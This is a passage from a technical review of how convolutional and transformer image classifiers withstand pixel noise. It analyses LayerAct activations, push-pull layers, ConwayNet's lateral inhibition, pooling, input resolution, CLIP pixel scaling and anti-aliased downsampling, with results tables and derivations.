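2. The logistic curve turns them into factors of 0.80, 0.27 and 0.40.
3. Multiplying by the original pre-activations gives activations of 0.72, −0.08 and 0.

The usual noise changes the pre-activations to 1.02, −0.42 and 0.09, and the activations become 0.81, −0.11 and 0.04. The absolute shifts add up to 0.15, or 19% of the clean activations, compared with 0.20, or 25%, with SiLU. The noise raises the first pre-activation but also widens the spread across the layer, so unit 1's factor barely changes.

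Unlike layer normalization, LayerAct keeps differences in strength between images. In the earlier example with pre-activations (4, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0), both images get the same factors, but the first image's activations are (3.09, 1, 0) and the second's are half as large.

The factor q has to be continuous. In ReLU, an element-wise function, q steps from 0 to 1 where z is zero, so the output doesn't jump. In LayerAct, the same step would happen where z equals the layer mean. If the mean were 2, a unit's output would jump from 0 to 2 as z passed 2, and a tiny amount of noise could cause the jump.

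### What the bound shows

Yoon and Lim argue for LayerAct by comparing upper bounds. For noise δ_i in unit i, the element-wise bound on the change in q is K|δ_i|, with K again the steepest slope of q. The LayerAct bound is about

K|δ_i − μ_δ|/s,

where μ_δ is the average noise in the layer. They conclude that LayerAct has the lower bound, provided that the layer's spread s is much larger than the noise.

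If the noise averages to zero over the layer, dividing by the spread s lowers the bound only when s is greater than 1, even if s is much larger than the noise. The main networks have batch normalization just before the activation function. With a learned scale of 1 and no offset, this normalization makes s about 1 on clean images, so the two bounds are nearly equal.

The function with the smaller upper bound can also have the larger actual change. For unit 1 above, the bound on the change in q is 0.030 for SiLU and 0.044 for LA-SiLU, but q actually changes by 0.024 with SiLU and 0.008 with LA-SiLU.

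Noise can also shift activations more under LayerAct than under SiLU. Suppose a layer has pre-activations of −6, −5 and −4, and noise changes the first two to −5.9 and −5.1. All three units are saturated under SiLU, and the total shift is 0.004. LayerAct compares each unit with the layer mean of −5, so none of them is saturated, and the total shift is 0.205. Relative to the clean activations, both shifts are about 3%. Batch normalization makes such a layer unlikely, but the bound does not exclude it.

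Strong noise causes a further problem by increasing the spread of the layer's pre-activations. If the noise in a layer is as large as the clean spread, every normalized value shrinks by a factor of √2. For a unit with z = 2 in a layer with mean 0 and spread 1, the factor then drops from 0.88 to 0.80, and the output falls by 0.15 even if the unit's own pre-activation received no noise. With SiLU, that unit's output would not change. The bound does not account for this effect, although much of the noise in ImageNet-C is strong.

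In the MNIST network with 512 hidden units, both LayerAct functions fluctuated much less than any element-wise function, whether the noise had a mean of 0 or 1. The fluctuation also varied much less from image to image, which is what Yoon and Lim designed the functions to do. The pre-activations of all the networks fluctuated by similar amounts, so smaller weights can't explain the result. But Yoon and Lim measured only absolute shifts, and without the size of the clean activations, it is unclear how much the fluctuation fell relative to the signal.

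### LayerAct on noisy images

The accuracies under noise, all with batch normalization, are:

| Network | Test set | ReLU | SiLU | LA-SiLU | LA-HardSiLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10-C | 50.3 | 50.2 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| ResNet32 | CIFAR-10-C | 53.07 | 52.37 | 54.02 | 55.36 |
| ResNet44 | CIFAR-10-C | 56.39 | 53.12 | 55.29 | 57.45 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet-C | 34.40 | 29.74 | 36.16 | 32.21 |
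| ResNet101 | ImageNet-C | 36.29 | not tested | 39.62 | not tested |

The fairest comparison is between SiLU and LA-SiLU, which use the same logistic curve. LA-SiLU does better in every case, by 1.6 to 2.2 points on CIFAR-10-C and 6.4 points on ImageNet-C, so computing the factor from the whole layer seems to help.

The advantage over ReLU is less certain. With 20 layers, LA-SiLU leads ReLU by 1.5 points, or 2.7 standard errors, so the difference is probably real. With 44 layers, LA-SiLU does worse than ReLU under noise, and neither LayerAct function differs significantly from ReLU over all corruptions. On ImageNet-C with ResNet-50, LA-SiLU leads ReLU by 1.8 points, which is hardly more than the gap between ReLU and leaky ReLU, and LA-HardSiLU does worse than ReLU. The lead with ResNet-101 is larger, at 3.3 points, but it also comes from one run per function.

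LA-SiLU loses little or no accuracy on clean images compared with ReLU. It scores 91.6% against 91.3% with ResNet20, 78.62% against 77.71% with ResNet-50, and 79.12% against 79.24% with ResNet-101.

Even so, LayerAct provides only a small part of the benefit of layer normalization, which raised ResNet20's accuracy under noise by about 12 points. This is probably because LayerAct corrects only the factor q, while the other factor, z, still carries any mismatch with the stored batch statistics into the next layer.

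With layer normalization instead of batch normalization, SiLU and LA-SiLU are the same function when the learned scale is 1 and the offset is 0. Training can change these values, and with 44 layers LA-SiLU scores 69.53% under noise, compared with 65.67% for SiLU. LA-SiLU's score is the highest under noise in any of the CIFAR-10 experiments, but this network classifies only 86.88% of clean images correctly, about 5 points below the batch-normalized ReLU network.

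### Push-pull layers

LayerAct uses one mean and one variance for the whole layer, whereas a push-pull layer combines responses from the same part of the image. Strisciuglio, Lopez-Antequera and Petkov (2019), in *A Push-Pull Layer Improves Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, modelled the push-pull layer on neurons in the visual cortex that are excited by a pattern and inhibited by the same pattern with reversed contrast. The layer replaces only the first convolution of a network.

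The layer applies a learned filter k, the push filter, and a second filter with opposite signs, the pull filter. The pull filter is an enlarged copy of k, stretched by a factor h, so it adds no weights to learn. The output is

ReLU(k ∗ x) − α · ReLU(−k↑ ∗ x),

where ∗ stands for convolution, k↑ for the enlarged filter and α for the strength of the inhibition.

A one-dimensional example shows what the wider filter can do. Let the push filter have weights −1 and 1, and let the enlarged filter have weights −½, −½, ½ and ½. With α = 1:

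- At an edge from 0.4 to 0.8, the push response is 0.4 and the pull response is zero after ReLU, so the output is 0.4.
- At an edge from 0.8 to 0.4, the push response is zero after ReLU and the pull response is 0.4, so the output is −0.4.
- In a blank region with pixel noise σ, the output has a root-mean-square size of 1.20σ. The push filter alone, without ReLU, would give 1.41σ.

Both edges keep their full response while the noise falls by 15%, because the wider filter averages over more pixels.

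If h = 1, the two filters have the same size and the layer is an element-wise function of u = k ∗ x. It passes positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by α. With α = 1 it outputs u, as an ordinary convolution does. Strisciuglio and colleagues trained a 16-layer WideResNet, a residual network with extra channels, on CIFAR-10 with several settings. They report the noise as a variance, which the table converts to σ.

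| First layer | Clean | σ = 0.032 | σ = 0.071 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | 95.91 | 81.24 | 40.57 | 22.54 |
| h = 1, α = 0.5 | 96.01 | 82.90 | 42.80 | 27.49 |
| h = 1, α = 1 | 95.83 | 83.38 | 44.05 | 28.83 |
| h = 1, α = 1.5 | 95.81 | 82.15 | 39.21 | 22.68 |
| h = 2, α = 0.5 | 95.62 | 86.82 | 58.85 | 41.14 |
| h = 2, α = 1 | 95.45 | 85.06 | 55.44 | 36.09 |
| h = 2, α = 1.5 | 95.62 | 88.02 | 58.89 | 36.83 |

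The first and third rows are for the same function, so the gap between them (3.5 points at σ = 0.071 and 6.3 at σ = 0.1) must come from differences between training runs. Given that variation, none of the element-wise settings is clearly better than the ordinary convolution. The wider pull filter adds 15 to 18 points at σ = 0.071, far more than the difference between runs.

The push-pull layer with h = 2 and α = 1 also improved WideResNets of other depths and widths, raising accuracy at σ = 0.071 by 8 to 15 points across seven architectures. In the 28-layer network with the most channels, accuracy rose from 48.56% to 63.15%. Accuracy on clean images never fell by more than half a point. On CIFAR-100, the same network gained 5.9 points at this noise level and lost 0.4 on clean images, but it did slightly worse than the original network under the strongest noise.

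Results on MNIST are less consistent. At σ = 0.45, accuracy changed by −1.1 to +13.3 points across four versions of LeNet-5, a small early convolutional network. The two versions with fewer filters in the second layer gained the most, partly because they started out less accurate under noise.

### A revised pull filter

The 2019 pull component is redundant without the enlargement, according to Bennabhaktula, Alegre and colleagues (2024), in *PushPull-Net*, and the table above agrees. Their version keeps both filters the same size and uses a different pull filter,

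w_pull = −w + w_max + w_min,

where w_max and w_min are the largest and smallest weights of the push filter. For push weights of −1, 0 and 3, the pull weights are 3, 2 and −1. The layer then averages the pull response over a small neighbourhood, applies ReLU and subtracts α times the result. Here α is usually learned, which had made training slow and the results inconsistent in the earlier design.

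To explain the benefit, Bennabhaktula and colleagues leave out the ReLUs, which lets them merge push and pull into a single filter. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, these merged filters responded most strongly to a middle band of spatial frequencies when α was small. They suggest that the filters therefore suppress high-frequency corruption such as noise.

The explanation is incomplete because averaging removes most of the high frequencies from the pull filter, so subtracting the pull response can't remove much high-frequency noise from the push response. The subtraction mainly reduces the response to low frequencies, such as the overall brightness of a region. Any reduction in noise would have to come from the ReLUs or from push filters that training has made smoother.

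The push-pull versions of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 were consistently more robust to corruption than the unmodified networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet with 100, 200 or all 1,000 classes. The best ResNet-50 has a mean corruption error of 49.95% on ImageNet-C. This is an average error rate that has not been divided by AlexNet's errors, so it is not comparable with the 76.7 quoted earlier. The network was also trained with PRIME, a method that alters the training images, so the result does not isolate the effect of the push-pull layer or of noise. A fixed α gives some control over the trade-off between performance on clean and corrupted images, so the added robustness may reduce accuracy on clean images.

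### Lateral inhibition in ConwayNet

In biology, lateral inhibition means that active neurons suppress their neighbours. Cohen and Gilmore use the term more loosely for a fixed rule that can raise or lower a unit's output depending on its surroundings. The rule is inspired by Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is on or off and its next state depends on how many of its neighbours are on.

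Their ConwayNet applies a smooth version of such a rule after tanh:

1. It rescales the layer's input and its tanh outputs from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1.
2. For each position, it averages the rescaled input over the eight neighbours. Call this average m.
3. It computes two gates from m. The birth gate B is largest near m = 5/8 and the survival gate S near m = 3/8.
4. It blends the gates according to the unit's own rescaled output v, giving (1 − v)B + vS.

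The rule has no learned parameters. (Deeper networks add a normalizing factor.)

In the basic version, a small change in v changes the new output by S − B times as much. With the published gate settings, this factor is about 0.46 at m = 3/8 and 0.01 at m = 0, so noise in a unit's own output almost disappears where the surrounding input is empty, as in the black background of a handwritten digit. Noise also reaches the gates through m, but averaging eight independent values reduces it by a factor of 2.8. On MNIST digits, the average size of S − B was 0.26 on the strokes and 0.03 elsewhere, so the rule both weakens the noise and favours the signal.

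Each baseline is the same tanh network without the rule. On MNIST, the rule raises the accuracy of a network with two convolutional layers from 76.4% to 91.7% under Gaussian, shot and impulse noise at the ImageNet-C strengths, and lowers its clean accuracy from 98.9% to 98.6%. On EMNIST, which contains handwritten letters as well as digits, accuracy under noise rises by 33 points and clean accuracy falls by about a point. Clean accuracy falls by a few points on pictures of clothing and on Japanese characters.

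How much the rule helps depends heavily on the type of noise. On MNIST-C, a standard set of corrupted digits, it doubles accuracy under impulse noise from 41.7% to 83.5% but leaves accuracy under shot noise at 85.0%. Shot noise keeps black pixels black, so the rule has no background noise to suppress.

The gains are smaller in the 40-layer network for CIFAR-10. Averages over five training runs are:

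| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.0 | 91.8 |
| Gaussian | 68.8 | 74.8 |
| Shot | 74.5 | 79.5 |
| Impulse | 76.3 | 79.2 |
| Speckle | 75.5 | 80.3 |

This network loses no clean accuracy, and its accuracy improved under every type of noise in all five pairs of runs. The gain may be smaller than in the small network because an ordinary convolution processes the image before the rule is first applied, whereas the small network applies the rule directly to the image.

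Cohen and Gilmore chose the rule and other settings while working with these datasets, and they didn't keep a separate test set for the final comparison. That could produce differences of a few points, but is very unlikely to produce a gain of 15 or 33 points.

### How much comes from blurring

In the small MNIST network, Cohen and Gilmore replaced the birth and survival gates with a weighted average of each unit's output and the blurred layer input. This simpler mechanism achieved nearly the same result. They also tested blurring the layer's output and, separately, a published filter that compares each activation with its surroundings.

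| Change to the network | Clean | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9 | 76.4 |
| Birth and survival gates | 98.6 | 91.7 |
| Blurred input, weight 0.9 | 98.8 | 87.2 |
| Blurred input, weight 0.95 | 97.9 | 90.9 |
| Blurred output, weight 0.95 (one run) | 99.2 | 83.4 |
| Surround filter | 99.1 | 86.7 |

The strongest input blur recovers 95% of the gain but lowers clean accuracy more than the gates do. The surround filter recovers two-thirds of the gain with no loss of accuracy on clean images. Most of the benefit under noise therefore doesn't require anything like the Game of Life. The push-pull results fit this pattern, since the gain there depended on a wider filter.

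The small network was almost as accurate under noise when it was trained without error signals passing through the gates (91.8%, compared with 92.2%). The rule must therefore reduce the effect of noise mainly while the network processes an image, rather than by changing what the network learns.

The rule can also lower accuracy under noise. After the same amount of training on MNIST, a fully connected network reached 97.1% under noise without the rule and only 85.2% with it. Each of the network's units combines all 784 pixels, so it can already average out much of the noise without the rule. In two-layer versions trained to the same clean accuracy, the rule raised accuracy under noise by 5.2 points, but only the network without the rule continued to improve with further training.

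## Comparisons of pretrained models: filters, resolution, pooling and input scaling

In the push-pull and ConwayNet experiments, much of the protection against noise came from averaging over neighbouring pixels or activations. Ordinary networks also average in their first filters and in pooling, and software averages pixels when it shrinks a photograph to the size a network expects. Kim and colleagues compared such design choices across 1,174 pretrained models, then trained smaller sets of networks to test the choices under controlled conditions. They concluded that networks resist Gaussian noise better with wider first filters, lower input resolution, average instead of max pooling, and weaker scaling of the pixel values before the first layer.

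### Ranks and accuracies

The models come from timm, a public library of image classifiers that often includes several versions of one design. For example, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 are vision transformers of the same "base" size with patches of 16 and 32 pixels. Kim and colleagues ranked all the models by accuracy on clean ImageNet images and again by accuracy under noise, and measured robustness by the change in rank.

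They justify the measure by assuming that accuracy falls linearly as σ increases. Suppose model A starts at 75% and loses 10 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in σ, while model B starts at 80% and loses 15. Both reach 65% at σ = 0.1, and A is more accurate under stronger noise. A model therefore moves up the ranking by losing accuracy more slowly than the models above it.

But the number of places also depends on how many models have similar accuracy. A ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet alone had the largest gain in the study, 506 places. The table compares it with three related models, two of which were first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset with about 21,000 classes.

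| Model and training data | Clean | Noisy | Loss (points) | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 79.15 | 62.21 | 16.9 | 375 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 74.90 | 58.44 | 16.5 | 506 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21k first | 84.53 | 71.19 | 13.3 | 65 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet-21k first | 80.71 | 65.31 | 15.4 | 327 |

When trained on ImageNet alone, ViT-B/32 gains 131 more places in the ranking than ViT-B/16, although the two lose almost the same accuracy and ViT-B/32 is still 3.8 points less accurate under noise. When pretrained on ImageNet-21k, ViT-B/32 gains 262 more places than ViT-B/16, even though it loses 2.1 points more accuracy.

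How closely the models are spaced in accuracy explains most of this. Between the two ImageNet-only models, one point of accuracy corresponds to about 50 places in the clean ranking but only 22 in the noisy one. If ViT-B/32 had lost as much accuracy as ViT-B/16, its accuracy would have dropped to about 58.0%. Interpolating between the published ranks puts it near place 581, which is still a gain of about 494 places. So about 119 of the 131 extra places come from the model's starting position rather than from how well it withstood noise.

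Kim and colleagues stress that they compare rank changes only within pairs of similar models. As this example shows, that does not remove the problem when the two models start at different ranks. Their main table contains nine pairs that differ only in patch size and twelve that differ only in resolution. Counting the pairs in which the proposed choice does better gives:

| Choice | Better change in rank | Smaller loss of accuracy | Higher noisy accuracy |
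|---|---|---|---|
| Larger patches | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Lower resolution | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 |

Only lower resolution, not larger patches, therefore keeps its advantage when measured by accuracy. Support for wide first filters has to come from the theory and from controlled training.

### Wider first filters

An averaging filter k pixels wide has k² weights of 1/k², so by the one-layer formula it multiplies the variance of independent pixel noise by k² × 1/k⁴ = 1/k². Widening the filter from 16 to 32 pixels cuts the noise variance to a quarter and its standard deviation to half.

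Kim and colleagues proved the same rate for low-pass filters in general, which keep slow changes in brightness across the image and suppress rapid ones. Independent noise has the same average energy at every spatial frequency. They assume that a filter of width k multiplies a pattern of frequency r by at most (1 + βkr)^(−1−δ), where β and δ are positive constants that don't depend on k. In two dimensions, the frequencies near r form a ring, so their number grows in proportion to r. The noise energy that gets through is then at most a constant times

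∫₀^∞ r(1 + βkr)^(−2−2δ) dr = 1/(2δ(1 + 2δ)β²k²).

The substitution u = 1 + βkr gives this result, in which the width appears only as 1/k².

Kim and colleagues checked the assumption on averaging filters and Gaussian blurs, but not on trained filters. The rate depends on the weights getting smaller as the filter gets wider, and training is free to make them larger again. The theorem also covers only the noise, while a wide filter can weaken the signal too. For example, with pixel noise of σ = 0.32, two averaging filters give:

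| | 16 pixels wide | 32 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the output | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Response to an area of brightness 0.5 that fills the filter | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Response to an 8-by-8 spot of brightness 0.5 on black | 0.125 | 0.031 |

The wider filter doubles the ratio of signal to noise for the large area but halves it for the small spot.

A network with small patches keeps more detail and can still do the same averaging later. The mean of the averages of four neighbouring 16×16-pixel patches is exactly the average of the 32×32-pixel patch they form, with the same noise. This could be one reason why the models with smaller patches were more accurate under noise in all nine pairs.

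Kim and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on five datasets of pets, aircraft, birds, cars and mixed objects, varying only the first filter. The training images had no added noise, and the test images had noise with σ between 0.1 and 0.22. Wider first filters gave higher accuracy under noise, and the error tended to fall with the square of the width. These results are measured in accuracy rather than rank, so the problem with ranks doesn't affect them.

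Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, ran a similar experiment on ImageNet. They took four convolutional designs and replaced the usual first stage, a 7-by-7 filter followed by max pooling, with a patch embedding like that of a vision transformer. All the networks had the same training recipe and needed about the same amount of computation. Averaged over the four designs, the results were:

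| First stage | Clean accuracy | Error on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| 7-by-7 filter and max pooling | 79.8 | 48.7 |
| 4-pixel patches | 79.9 | 49.4 |
| 8-pixel patches | 79.8 | 46.4 |
| 16-pixel patches | 78.1 | 43.6 |

The 16-pixel patches lower the error by 5 points but also reduce clean accuracy by 1.7 points. The 4-pixel patches, which are narrower than the original filter, do slightly worse than that filter. This order fits the theory, although the error is an average over all 15 corruptions, most of which are not noise.

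Differences in computation are one likely reason that larger patches help here but not in the pretrained transformers. Wang and colleagues added layers to the networks with large patches to keep the total computation constant. A ViT-B/32 has no added layers, and it divides a 224-pixel image into 49 patches instead of 196, so it does much less computation than a ViT-B/16.

Another comparison of pretrained transformers found no consistent effect of patch size. In *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) tested versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. OpenAI had trained all the versions on the same data. The test images covered six areas, including driving, medical scans and satellite photographs, and were corrupted by blur, rotation, noise and other changes. The version with 16-pixel patches had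 a lower corruption error than the version with 32-pixel patches in three areas and a higher one in the other three.

For networks trained to resist optimized perturbations, *Robust Principles* (Xu, Peng and colleagues) gives the opposite advice and recommends a convolutional first stage over patches.

### Lower resolution

Shrinking a noisy photograph averages its pixels. If each new pixel is the mean of s × s old ones, the noise variance falls from σ² to σ²/s². Kim and colleagues proved that any low-pass filter whose width grows in proportion to s reduces the variance at this rate. Going from 384 to 224 pixels a side means s = 1.71, which leaves 34% of the noise variance and 58% of the standard deviation.

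This applies only if the photograph already contains the noise before it is shrunk, as with camera noise. If a test adds noise after resizing, the noise has the same σ per pixel at both resolutions. The larger image has more pixels for each part of the object, so the network has more noise values to average.

Among the pretrained models, noise always reduced the higher-resolution version's accuracy more. The effect was largest for the smallest transformer, which scored 40.34% under noise at 224 pixels and 30.50% at 384. An early ViT-B/16 scored 60.91% under noise at the lower resolution and 54.91% at the higher one. But in six of the twelve pairs, the two versions were within one point under noise. The higher resolution had given these models 0.7 to 4.5 points more on clean images, so in many cases noise only cancelled that gain.

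In the controlled ResNet-50 experiments, which used resolutions of up to 896 pixels, models also handled noise better with smaller images. This may not hold for other kinds of corruption. In the tests by Koddenbrock and colleagues, the large CLIP transformer had a lower corruption error at 336 pixels than at 224 in all six areas. Part of this advantage comes from higher accuracy on clean images at 336 pixels, since the measure counts all errors. When they measured only the errors that corruption added, each resolution did better in three areas.

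### Average and max pooling

Suppose a pooling window holds k activations with independent noise of mean zero and variance σ². The error of their average also has mean zero, and its variance, by the same sum of squared weights, is k × σ²/k² = σ²/k.

The maximum has a positive bias. It is always at least as large as the noisy value of the activation that was largest before the noise, and that activation's noise averages to zero. The average of the noisy maximum therefore can't be below the clean maximum. For two activations a and b, the size of the bias follows from the formula for rectified noise, because

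max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a).

If a and b have equal clean values, the noise in b − a has a standard deviation of √2σ. ReLU turns it into an offset of 0.399 × √2σ = 0.56σ. The bias grows slowly with the size of the window. With equal clean values throughout the window, Kim and colleagues' figures correspond to:

| Activations in the window | Typical error of the average | Bias of the maximum | Typical error of the maximum |
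|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50σ | 1.03σ | 1.25σ |
| 9 | 0.33σ | 1.49σ | 1.60σ |
| 16 | 0.25σ | 1.77σ | 1.85σ |
| 25 | 0.20σ | 1.97σ | 2.03σ |

If one activation is far larger than the rest, max pooling copies it, so the bias disappears and the typical error is σ. Averaging then gives a smaller absolute error but a larger error relative to the signal. For example, with one activation of 1, eight of 0 and noise with σ = 0.1, the average is 0.11 and its typical error is 0.033, or 30% of the signal. The maximum is 1 and its typical error is 0.1, or 10%.

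The theorem also assumes independent noise, but the filters before the pooling step overlap. ResNet-50 moves its 7-by-7 filter two pixels at a time, so neighbouring outputs share 35 of their 49 pixels. If the noise in each pair of the nine activations in a window had a correlation of 0.5, the squared error of the maximum would be about 3 times that of the average, compared with 23 times for independent noise.

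To see how much pooling matters in practice, Kim and colleagues changed only the pooling step in the stem of three networks. The "D" versions of ResNet use three small filters in the stem instead of one large one, and they average activations before later downsampling steps. Each figure is an average test accuracy under noise over five training runs, with max pooling first and average pooling second:

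| Dataset | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50-D | ResNet-101-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 27.3 / 43.1 | 31.5 / 44.8 | 39.1 / 49.5 |
| Pets | 41.8 / 49.3 | 47.8 / 53.6 | 51.0 / 56.3 |
| Cars | 42.2 / 51.2 | 54.8 / 55.3 | 56.0 / 56.4 |
| Mixed objects | 57.2 / 60.8 | 59.8 / 61.6 | 62.1 / 63.7 |
| Birds | 26.1 / 26.8 | 26.0 / 31.1 | 29.0 / 32.2 |

Average pooling does better in all 15 comparisons, by 5.6 points on average. The 15.8-point gain for ResNet-50 on aircraft is about seven standard errors, but the 0.7-point gain on birds could easily be chance. Clean accuracy in the two D networks changed by −1.6 to +1.1 points. The pooling result has the best experimental support of the four findings, because the networks differ only in their pooling and the measure is accuracy.

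The theory works less well for a third option, nearest-neighbour pooling, which keeps one fixed activation from each window. It has no bias and an error of σ, so it should beat max pooling when activations are equal, but it did worse in 11 of 15 cases in the experiments. Max pooling may do better than the error formula suggests because it picks out strong responses, which carry more signal.

Averaging is also biased under some kinds of noise. If impulse noise replaces 10% of the pixels with black or white in a patch of brightness 0.2, the average rises by 0.03. Max pooling is much worse, because a 3-by-3 window contains at least one white pixel 37% of the time. Kim and colleagues suggest median pooling for impulse noise, since the median of a flat patch stays correct as long as noise replaces fewer than half of its pixels.

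### What averaging leaves behind

The advantage of average pooling is compatible with Tomasini and colleagues' argument that spatial pooling after ReLU can make a network more sensitive to noise. Kim and colleagues assume that the noise entering pooling has zero mean, but in ResNet-50 the noise has already passed through a ReLU, which gives it a nonzero mean that averaging does not remove.

For example, if nine units have clean pre-activations of zero and independent noise of standard deviation s, their average after ReLU has a typical error of 0.44s, most of it from the offset. Their maximum has a typical error of 1.60s, so average pooling is still a much better choice.

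How much the offset matters depends on the next layer. *Impact of internal noise on convolutional neural networks* shows that, after an output layer, the variance of independent noise grows with the sum of the squared weights, while that of shared noise grows with the square of the summed weights. Two of its small digit classifiers have similar clean accuracy (92.32% and 92.11%) and almost the same sum of squared weights for the digit 1 (about 6,130 and 6,280). But the magnitude of the summed weights is 659 in one network and 28 in the other, so an equal offset in every hidden unit would shift the score for that digit 23 times as much in the network with the larger sum.

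### Pixel scaling in CLIP models

Before the first layer, software usually subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation. CLIP models divide by about 0.27. Many supervised transformers (those trained on class labels) divide by 0.5, a convention from the Inception networks. Other models use ImageNet statistics and divide by about 0.23.

Kim and colleagues argue that CLIP's normalization constants make it vulnerable to noise. If the network after normalization has a Lipschitz constant L, the model's sensitivity to pixel changes is at most L divided by the smallest of the three channel standard deviations. That smallest value is 0.2613 for CLIP and 0.5 for Inception scaling, so for the same L, CLIP's bound is 0.5/0.2613 = 1.91 times as high.

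This factor alone can't explain the vulnerability, because the scaling multiplies the image and the noise equally. Dividing the first-layer weights by 1.91 and adjusting the biases would cancel the scaling exactly, leaving the network's scores for every clean and noisy image unchanged. The bound would not change either, since L would fall by the same factor.

The experiments do show that the constants matter for CLIP models. Kim and colleagues took pretrained ViT-B/16 models, trained them further on pet photographs with each set of constants, and tested them under noise. Some of the test accuracies were:

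| Pretrained model | CLIP constants | Inception constants | ImageNet constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, OpenAI's data | 70.2 | 77.3 | 58.4 |
| CLIP, LAION-2B data | 54.0 | 75.6 | 51.4 |
| Supervised, ImageNet | 88.2 | 89.2 | 87.9 |
| Supervised, ImageNet-21k | 91.9 | 92.6 | 92.0 |

Switching to Inception constants raises the accuracy of the LAION-2B model by 21.6 points. But switching the supervised models to CLIP's constants lowers their accuracy by a point or less, and they remain far ahead of both CLIP models. If the factor of 1.91 were enough to cause a large drop in accuracy, the supervised models should have shown one too.

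The constants may instead affect the further training. A first-layer weight's gradient and the effect of changing that weight are both proportional to the weight's input. With inputs about half as large, each training step therefore changes the first layer's outputs three to four times less, which may preserve more of what CLIP had learned. Some results on clean images fit this explanation. In one CLIP model trained further on aircraft, Inception constants raised clean accuracy from 67.3% to 79.2% and noisy accuracy from 49.7% to 69.5%. Keeping CLIP's constants and lowering the first layer's learning rate would test this explanation.

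Kim and colleagues looked for other causes. They replaced parts of a CLIP model with the matching parts of a supervised one, which raised accuracy on noisy pet images from 58.4% to at most 63.8%. But weights from different networks often don't work together, and one swap cut clean accuracy to about 41%, so the test can't rule out the pretrained weights as the cause. They also suspected an extra layer normalization that CLIP places before its first transformer block, but in their experiment this layer improved accuracy under noise.

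The comparison on ImageNet again depends on the measure. All four CLIP versions of ViT-B/16 fell in the accuracy ranking under noise, and all four supervised versions rose. On average, the CLIP versions were still more accurate under noise (69.2% against 67.2%), but they lost slightly more accuracy (16.5 points against 15.4). The difference in loss is clearer between two models with similar clean accuracy. A CLIP version fell from 85.29% to 67.06%, and a supervised one from 85.10% to 74.50%, though these two also differ in training data and recipe.

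### Anti-aliased downsampling

Many networks shrink their grids by keeping every second value in each direction. A row of 1, 0, 1, 0 then becomes 1, 1 or 0, 0, depending on which value is kept first, so fine stripes turn into flat areas. This error is called aliasing. Anti-aliased downsampling blurs the grid first, so fine patterns fade instead of turning into false coarse ones.

Blurring also reduces noise. Keeping every second value leaves the variance of independent noise at σ², while averaging 2-by-2 blocks first cuts it to σ²/4. Dropping values does not increase independent noise in the ones that remain, so *WaveCNet* (2021) overstates the problem for this kind of noise when it describes ordinary downsampling as accumulating random noise. *WaveCNet* replaces the usual downsampling steps with a wavelet transform, which separates coarse structure from fine detail, to make the network more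 robust to noise.

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) added a blur to max pooling, so the network takes the maximum at every position, blurs the result and then downsamples it. This was meant to make predictions more stable when an image shifts by a pixel, but it also raised accuracy on ImageNet and made the networks more stable under several corruptions, including noise. *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2021) reports lower errors on every ImageNet-C corruption except pixelation and blur, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. Its networks do not blur at the first convolution, because the filter there is already wide. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) applies anti-aliasing to vision transformers, again to handle shifts rather than noise.

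Two comparisons by Kim and colleagues suggest how much anti-aliasing helps against noise. ResNet-50-C and ResNet-50-D have the same stem, but only the D version averages before its later downsampling steps. It did better under noise on all five datasets, by 12.7 points on cars and by 1.3 to 4.3 on the others, though the difference on pets means little because accuracy there varied by about 10 points between runs. The second comparison tested ResNet-AA, which uses average pooling in the stem and at every later downsampling step. Its mean advantage over the networks in the pooling experiment that already averaged in the stem was only 0.4 points across 15 comparisons, so further averaging seems to add little once the stem averages.

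### Transformers and convolutional networks

Vision transformers often withstand noise better than convolutional networks. In *HOLE* (2025), Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 images lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 89.5% to 63.0% and that of a vision transformer from 96.0% to 91.5%. When impulse noise replaced 10% of the pixels, the ResNet-50 fell to 10%, the level of random guessing, and the transformer to 62%. *The Neuromorphic Supremacy* (2026) found the same ranking under impulse noise, and training with noisy images improved all its models without changing that ranking. With a filtering layer in front of the transformer, accuracy stayed above 95% up to a noise level of 0.35, while the transformer alone fell to about 43% at 0.3.

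Such pairs are weak evidence about the cause, because networks of the same type can differ just as much. The 20-layer ReLU network in *Geometric Monomial (GEM)* scored 24% on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.1, 39 points below the ResNet-50 in *HOLE*. That gap is larger than the 28.5 points between the same ResNet-50 and the transformer.

The CLIP models that Koddenbrock and colleagues tested make a fairer comparison because they share their training data. ViT-B/16 had a lower corruption error than ResNet-50 in all six areas, but ResNet-101 did better than both base-size transformers on photographs of industrial parts. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* also finds that transformers generally rely on more robust features, though the convolutional EfficientNet comes close. It finds that the number of parameters does not determine how robust the features are, and it links robust features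 to low spatial frequencies, which averaging preserves.

*Robust Onion* (2026) extends the comparison to object detectors, which locate objects as well as name them. Large transformer detectors consistently did better than convolutional ones. Detectors built on similar image-processing networks had similar robustness even when their other parts differed, with 3 exceptions among 23. This suggests that the image-processing network affects robustness more than the other parts do.

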